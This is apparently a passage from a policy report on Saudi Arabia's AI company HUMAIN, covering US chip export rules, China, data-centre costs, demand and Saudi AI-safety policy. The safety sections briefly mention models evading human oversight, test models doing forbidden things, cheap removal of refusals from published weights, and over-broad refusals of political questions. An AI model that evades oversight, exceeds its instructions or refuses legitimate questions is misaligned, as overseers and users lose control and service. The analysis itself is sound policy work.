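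The UAE had the same difficulty until 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved it from D:4 to A:5. The department still applies the chip requirement to the UAE, except for government agencies and approved companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

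That hurts HUMAIN, because Amazon and xAI are its two largest named customers. Either can now send chips to its own data centre in the UAE without a licence, while a shipment to Riyadh needs one, which could come late or never. A company planning its next 100 megawatts in the Gulf therefore has a good reason to choose the UAE, even if Saudi electricity is cheaper.

The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's part in the war on Iran, its export controls and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it was unclear what the US had got in return. Saudi Arabia could presumably make a similar case, but it may not welcome the terms G42 accepted, since it presents its AI programme as sovereign. To keep their place on the list, G42 and Core42 must become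 American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies.

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of Gulf technology policy, told Hancock that HUMAIN is preparing for "a G42-style arrangement" by bringing in outside investors. If he is right, HUMAIN might have to accept a large American shareholding to get a dependable supply of chips, even though it is meant to free the kingdom from foreign control.

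### China

American officials held up chips for G42 before 2025 because they feared the technology would leak to Chinese companies. Kahn found that some national security experts had similar worries about HUMAIN. Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and Aramco, now HUMAIN's minority owner, has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

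One risk is that Chinese firms get the use of American chips, by smuggling them or by renting time on them in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting, which AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described as aimed at remote access through overseas data centres. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, and covers centres that supply significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. HUMAIN could violate the rule by letting MiniMax train a successor to humain-m3 on Saudi machines. Running the existing model for a Saudi bank is different, because no Chinese company would be using the chips.

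The other worry is the spread of Chinese models themselves. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the free distribution of model weights a deliberate Chinese strategy "to expand global dependence". The report dealt mainly with American companies that use Chinese models, but HUMAIN's choice of MiniMax for its Arabic model fits the same pattern.

No US official appears to have commented publicly on humain-m3, and it is unclear whether HUMAIN has promised the US government anything about its Chinese partners beyond meeting its licence conditions. Those conditions let the government object in private, because the department that must approve HUMAIN's next shipment can ask about MiniMax first.

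Congress may tighten the rules further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days in November 2026 amid allegations about a customer's Chinese connections. Lawmakers used the episode to push three chip-control bills, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Before the board reinstated Huang, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how customers use the chips.

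### What 3 gigawatts would cost

Amin told Martin that the industry spends an average of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, and that HUMAIN has declared a build "towards 3 gigawatts". At that rate, 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion.

Amin's figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. The 100-megawatt Riyadh site that HUMAIN tendered in October is estimated to cost $1 billion for engineering, equipment and construction, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That is $10 million per megawatt, close to Amin's figure, for a building with power and cooling but no computers.

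The chips would cost at least as much again. GMT8 Press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, or nearly $29,000 each. At that price, the roughly 430 chips per megawatt in HUMAIN's Blackwell phase would cost about $12 million, or $37 billion for 3 gigawatts. This is probably low, since a working cluster also needs networking and storage. The AMD deal, at $10 billion for 500 megawatts, comes to $20 million per megawatt. If that price covers only computing equipment, equipping 3 gigawatts at the same rate would cost $60 billion.

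A full 3 gigawatts would therefore cost between $70 billion and $96 billion, two to three times what Amin's figure suggests. HUMAIN wouldn't have to find all of it, because hyperscalers buy their own chips. This gives the company a strong financial reason to prefer leasing data centre space to them, but they would own the computers in it.

### Who pays

Amin wants shareholders to provide 30 per cent of the money and outsiders 70 per cent. In September 2026 he said that HUMAIN was close to that goal but had not reached it. At that split, outsiders would provide $23 billion to $25 billion for the buildings alone.

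The largest outside commitment he named was $3 billion from Blackstone, the American private equity firm. This is probably the deal HUMAIN signed in October 2025 with AirTrunk, a data centre company Blackstone owns. Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* (2025) also put that deal at $3 billion. In November 2026 HUMAIN added $667 million from the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, to buy chips and build substations and grid connections. This followed a non-binding framework from January for up to $1.2 billion and 250 megawatts. Together the two come to about 15 per cent of the outside money the buildings would need.

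Infra owns no part of HUMAIN, but it is a Saudi state fund chaired by the economy minister. The telecoms company stc, which agreed in December 2025 to take 49 per cent of a data centre joint venture with HUMAIN, is also state-controlled. Money from these sources helps sovereignty because it is safe from foreign pressure, but the Saudi state still pays.

Kurt Davis of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has instructed the companies it owns to draw less on its funds. HUMAIN hopes to raise $2.5 billion from local and global investors for more data centres, and Amin has said he aims to list the company in both Riyadh and New York by 2029. Davis thought a listing would bring permanent capital and cheaper debt, but he had reservations about the timing, because in 2029 HUMAIN would be asking the public to invest while it was still building and had yet to spend most of the money.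 HUMAIN's growth also depends on licences that the US government has not yet issued.

HUMAIN also plans to invest abroad. Its proposed venture capital fund, first set at $10 billion, could open with more than that by the end of 2026. Amin said it will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. This is a way of buying customers. It may work, but a start-up that rents Saudi computers in exchange for an investment may leave once it has spent the money.

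### Is there enough demand?

"My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed," Amin told Martin. Two agreements partly support this, though "reserved" would be a safer word than "sold" because neither is final. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI computing, has agreed to take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the agreement as preliminary. The unnamed American customer wants 50 of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips, but the terms of that deal aren't final either.

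The claim is also less impressive than it sounds. Amin said lenders first ask who the customer is, so he delays construction until he has buyers. HUMAIN's capacity will therefore always be sold by the time it is built. This policy is prudent and protects HUMAIN from the worst outcome, empty data centres, but it doesn't show that customers will want 1.9 gigawatts in 2030, let alone 6.6 in 2034.

Much of the demand comes from a few buyers. The xAI site would account for over a quarter of HUMAIN's 1.9-gigawatt target. If xAI built in the UAE instead, HUMAIN would have to find a replacement of the same size or miss the target. Saudi demand should grow too, since the government wants public bodies to move to the cloud and the law favours keeping personal data in the country. Alvarez & Marsal counted 12 watts of data centre capacity per person in the kingdom, against about 50 in the UAE and the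 United States. The consultancy saw this as room to grow, although it could equally mean that Saudi companies have not yet needed more.

War is another danger. In early March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Hancock noted that this was the first time a military attack had directly hit and disrupted a major American technology company's data centres. Amazon moved its customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged". Foreign customers may now want a discount, insurance or a backup site outside the Gulf before they sign with HUMAIN, and any of these would reduce the 30 per cent saving that is supposed to attract them.

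Saudi users would have fewer options. A ministry that has to keep its data in the kingdom could not move to Europe for a few months, as Amazon did. It would need a second Saudi site with spare chips, so it would have to buy and get licences for more hardware than it normally uses. Geography helps a little, because Dammam is across the Gulf from Iran while Oxagon is on the other side of the peninsula.

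## What the Saudi leaders say and do about AI safety

Saudi officials and companies use "AI safety" and related phrases for four different concerns:

- Ethical use: whether people apply AI fairly and honestly.
- Data protection: who may collect, see and keep personal information.
- Security of systems: whether attackers can get into the models, the data or the machines.
- The dangers of the most capable models: whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or could act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. The second possibility is usually called loss of control.

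Progress on one aspect of AI safety does little for the others. A hospital could use AI fairly, protect its records and keep hackers out while running a model that would give anyone instructions for making a nerve agent.

### Alghamdi's speeches

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the fourth concern. Alghamdi told the summit that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Judging by Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023), he spent more time on benefits. He described an AI screening test for diabetic eye disease that was up to 92 per cent accurate, and a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women in AI skills. Saudi Arabia also joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which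 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models through deliberate misuse or failures of control.

Alghamdi came closest to the fourth concern in Seoul in May 2024. According to Bawaba AI, he told ministers there that general-purpose AI posed safety challenges, and he called for safety assessments and strict protocols. Saudi Arabia joined the ministers' closing statement, which named a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of severe risk.

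At a roundtable during the same summit, he praised open-source AI for spreading advanced tools to small developers and making the technology more transparent. He focused on the danger to privacy, which he thought strict data protection laws and technical measures could handle, according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests, a danger that privacy law can't address.

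By February 2026, when he spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, his emphasis had moved to adoption. He set out three pillars of Saudi policy: skills, infrastructure, and governance that makes AI "responsible and measurable" (Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026)). The third pillar is mainly about ethical use. In Geneva in July, he made his remarks in side meetings of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, where he met the head of the International Labour Organization, the head of the World Bank's digital work and Germany's digital minister. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*, he spoke of risk management tools, maturity assessments and accountability. The meetings also covered future risks to societies and labour markets.

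This shift came partly from the hosts, who had changed the summits' theme from safety to impact. The timing was still unfortunate, as Asharq Al-Awsat noted that from that July onwards Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported cases in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

### What Saudi Arabia joined

Alghamdi announced in New Delhi that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He said membership would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership* reports that the kingdom has also submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's public database of AI policy, the third-highest number in the world. That count does not measure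 whether anyone follows the policies.

The kingdom also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with 87 other countries and international organisations. Only one of its seven pillars, "secure and trusted AI", is directly about safety, and the signatories committed themselves to voluntary, non-binding governance, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*. The older texts from Bletchley and Seoul are stronger on the fourth concern, though they aren't binding either.

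SDAIA has also taken part in both editions of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Independent researchers write the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and governments nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts. SDAIA therefore probably advised on the text, although Al Riyadh Daily titled its article *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

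Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025) listed job losses, energy use, hacking and deepfakes among the main issues in the report's first edition. That edition also examined biological weapons and loss of control. Alghamdi had promised in Seoul that the kingdom would use the report to write its own policies, so a reader might expect the policies to cover those subjects.

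### The National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA launched its main policy on AI risk, the National AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2026. It applies to every government body and private organisation in the kingdom and addresses developers, operators and policymakers, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. The framework is not binding, but DGA Group expects binding rules to follow in time (*Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, 2026). An undated note on an earlier draft by the US International Trade Administration, *Saudi Arabia ICT*, mentioned "compliance requirements" for developers. Either SDAIA softened the text or the American officials read the draft as more binding than it was.

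The process has four stages, according to Ismail (2026), in *SDAIA launches 'National AI Risk Management Framework'*. (Gowling WLG counts five, because it splits the second in two.) An organisation rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, then multiplies the two:

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: under 1% | Low |
| 2 | Unlikely: 1–10% | Medium |
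| 3 | Likely: 10–50% | High |
| 4 | Near-certain: 50% or more | Catastrophic |

A product of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 16 catastrophic.

Suppose that a ministry wants an Arabic chatbot to answer residents' questions about renewing a permit. With made-up but plausible scores, the process would go like this:

1. **Context.** The ministry writes down what the chatbot is for, what it must not do (such as decide an application), what data it handles and where a person checks its work. This raises a difficulty at once. SDAIA's separate guideline on generative AI in government calls for human review of all outputs, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, but nobody can review a live answer before the resident reads it. The ministry might restrict the chatbot to answers that staff have approved in advance.
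2. **Identification and assessment.** If the chatbot composes its own answers, it will almost certainly give somebody the wrong deadline within a year (4), and that person might have to pay a fine (2). The product is 8, a high risk. Speakers of Levantine Arabic may get worse answers, as HUMAIN Chat's weak results in that dialect suggest. That is likely (3) and of medium impact (2), so it scores 6. A large leak of identity numbers is unlikely (2) but catastrophic (4), which makes 8.
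3. **Treatment.** The ministry can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. It could avoid most of the leak risk by never asking for identity numbers. It could reduce the deadline risk by linking every answer to the official page. If that moved the likelihood from near-certain to likely, the score would fall to 6. A contract could make the supplier pay for errors, but the ministry would keep its own duty to govern the system. Someone then decides whether to launch, launch with conditions or stop.
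4. **Monitoring and review.** Staff track error rates and investigate incidents. They reassess the risks when the supplier updates the model or the permit rules change.

This is sensible practice. SDAIA's own worked example, in an appendix, involves a lower-stakes use, a language model that helps civil servants draft internal reports, with a person checking everything and no sensitive data. SDAIA rates all eight of the example's risks as medium.

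The arithmetic works much less well for rare disasters. A catastrophe with less than a 1 per cent chance in a year scores 1 × 4 = 4, a medium risk. A trivial fault that is almost certain to happen gets the same score. Yet a chance of 0.9 per cent a year adds up to nearly 9 per cent over a decade. Even a 30 per cent yearly chance of a threat to public safety scores only 12, because the top band requires a catastrophe with at least a 50 per cent chance. Most worries about very capable models concern events of uncertain probability and enormous harm, and multiplying two four-point scales obscures how severe the harm would be.

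The framework lists loss of human control under human-machine interaction, beside over-reliance and excessive trust, so SDAIA may have been thinking mainly of staff who stop checking the machine rather than of a model that evades its operators. A separate category covers systems that do things they were not meant to do, and risks from several systems working together. This would include AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The first stage also includes assessing how much a system does without a person.

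The larger gap is in testing. Gowling WLG notes that the framework sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. A developer would have to consider cyberattacks as a possible misuse of its model, but it could guess how likely they are without testing whether the model can carry one out.

SDAIA presented the National AI Risk Management Framework to more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies at a forum in Riyadh, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

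### Ethics principles and law

The framework builds on SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles, which cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. Gowling WLG adds that the framework grounds its general principles in Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm. The Ethics Principles have no legal force of their own, but Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* points out that a company that ignored them could still face penalties if it also broke another law, such as the data protection law.

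Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI and has not announced plans to pass one, according to CMS. The draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 sounds like an exception, but it concerns "data embassies", which would let foreign bodies keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' law. The main instruments are these:

| Instrument | Status | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | In force | Yes | Data protection |
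| AI Ethics Principles | Published | No | Ethical use |
| Generative AI guidelines | Published | No | Ethical use and data protection |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Launched July 2026 | No | Mostly ethical use, with some of the other three |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Draft, consultation to August 2026 | No | Security of systems |
| AI-First Policy | Draft, consultation to July 2026 | Not settled | Faster government adoption, with human oversight |
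| Responsible AI Policy | Draft, consultation from April 2026 | Would impose duties | Ethical use, with audits |

The cybersecurity draft, *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines*, comes from a separate body, the National Cybersecurity Authority. Its four domains are governance, defence, resilience and outside suppliers, and DGA Group notes that it explicitly covers AI agents.

The Responsible AI Policy would bring the biggest change. Private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year, starting with large companies and high-risk sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. The consultancy Access Partnership says high-risk systems would also face audits and companies would get ethics labels showing how far they comply. SDAIA was still reviewing the responses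 after the consultation closed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy*.

As a large company, HUMAIN would presumably be among the first to register. How much registration achieved would depend on what counts as high risk. Rules based only on sector would cover a small diagnostic tool in a hospital and could miss a far more capable general-purpose model. SDAIA would also be supervising a company that has the same chairman.

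### HUMAIN's practice

Amin's remarks at HUMAIN's launches in 2026 were mostly about usefulness and access. When HUMAIN (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Amazon in May, he said that companies wanted "measurable value at scale" rather than experiments. The product was HUMAIN ONE, a platform that companies use to build and run AI agents. In September he presented humain-m3 as a response to the neglect of Arabic in frontier AI.

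HUMAIN ONE's safety features include Guardian, which checks that AI products perform reliably, and Eye, which looks for security risks and tries to reduce them. These address system security and some ordinary agent failures. Eye could also help with loss of control if it can detect an agent exceeding its instructions and stop it in time. The announcement describes the tools' purpose but gives no test results, so a buyer would have to find out how often they miss problems.

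In a safety policy, a developer commits to testing its own models for dangerous abilities and says what results would make it delay a release. Tools that customers use on their own agents serve a different purpose. A customer could also rent data-centre chips to train a dangerous model that HUMAIN never sees. Some limits on customers already come from abroad. The US government attaches security and reporting conditions to its chip licences, and MiniMax's licence for M3 forbids military use.

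### The order of humain-m3's release

According to GDN Online, HUMAIN let outsiders try the September preview of humain-m3 before finishing the model's safety training, and planned to publish the weights in October, once that training was complete.

A good argument for this order is that while the model runs only on HUMAIN's platform, the company can watch how people use it, block an abusive customer and switch the model off. It can do none of that after publishing the weights. Outside testers are also likely to find failures in Arabic dialects or on religious questions that the developers missed, and HUMAIN can use those in safety training more easily before thousands of people have their own copies.

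The first objection to giving people access in September is that an unfinished model may comply with requests that the finished one would refuse. A "research" label doesn't stop anyone from making such requests. The base model, M3, may have had its own safety training, but developers often find that further training weakens a model's refusals, and humain-m3 had a great deal of further training. The risk depends largely on how HUMAIN screened its users and whether it put filters in front of the model.

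The October target is more worrying than the preview. About a month is a short time to collect feedback, retrain so large a model and test it again, and a public date gives managers a reason to stop when the month is up. Even good safety training offers limited protection once the weights are published, because users can undo it fairly cheaply. HUMAIN therefore needs to know before publishing what the model could do for a malicious user once its refusals are removed. The seven benchmarks it announced don't measure this, because they test understanding and reasoning in Arabic. ALLaM 34B's respectable safety score on a handful of prompts doesn't show it either.

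HUMAIN's order of release would be reasonable if tests showed that humain-m3 gave little help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models provide. M3's own weights were already public, which limits how much danger an Arabic version could add.

### Surveillance and speech

Human rights groups worry more about what the Saudi state might do with AI than about what a model might do by itself. In May 2021 Human Rights Watch joined dozens of other groups and individuals in asking Google to halt its plan for a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. They argued that the government had spied on dissidents and that storing data in the kingdom would put more of it within the state's reach. Google said it had commissioned a human rights assessment, and it opened the region in 2023.

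The same objection applies more strongly to HUMAIN. Google could at least refuse a request for data and accept the consequences. But the Saudi state owns HUMAIN, runs the login that residents use for government services and employs the officials who enforce the privacy law. That law also lets public bodies process personal data without consent for security purposes. People tell chatbots about their health, faith and politics. Keeping those conversations on Saudi machines protects them from foreign governments but makes them easy for the Saudi police to obtain.

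Saudi courts have imposed very long sentences for speech online. In 2023 Human Rights Watch publicised the case of Muhammad al-Ghamdi (the surname is common), a retired teacher whom a court had sentenced to death over posts on X and activity on YouTube. None of this involved HUMAIN, which did not yet exist. But police could use a good Arabic language model to monitor everything people in the country write online, which is far more than officers could read themselves.

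The Crown Prince told Fox News in September 2023 that he was ashamed of the death sentence in the case, that the kingdom had bad laws and was changing them, and that he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. A court later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison. SDAIA can also cite its ethics principles, which include privacy and human rights, and its Data Monetization Policy of June 2026, which bans government bodies from selling raw data. That policy restrains companies that want government data but does little to restrain the government.

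Safety training that teaches a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe can also teach it to refuse a question about a jailed critic, and a test might score both refusals as "safe". HUMAIN could show which requests it wants its models to refuse by publishing the rules it trains them to follow. For surveillance, the most useful figures would be how often the authorities have asked for users' conversations and how often HUMAIN has refused.
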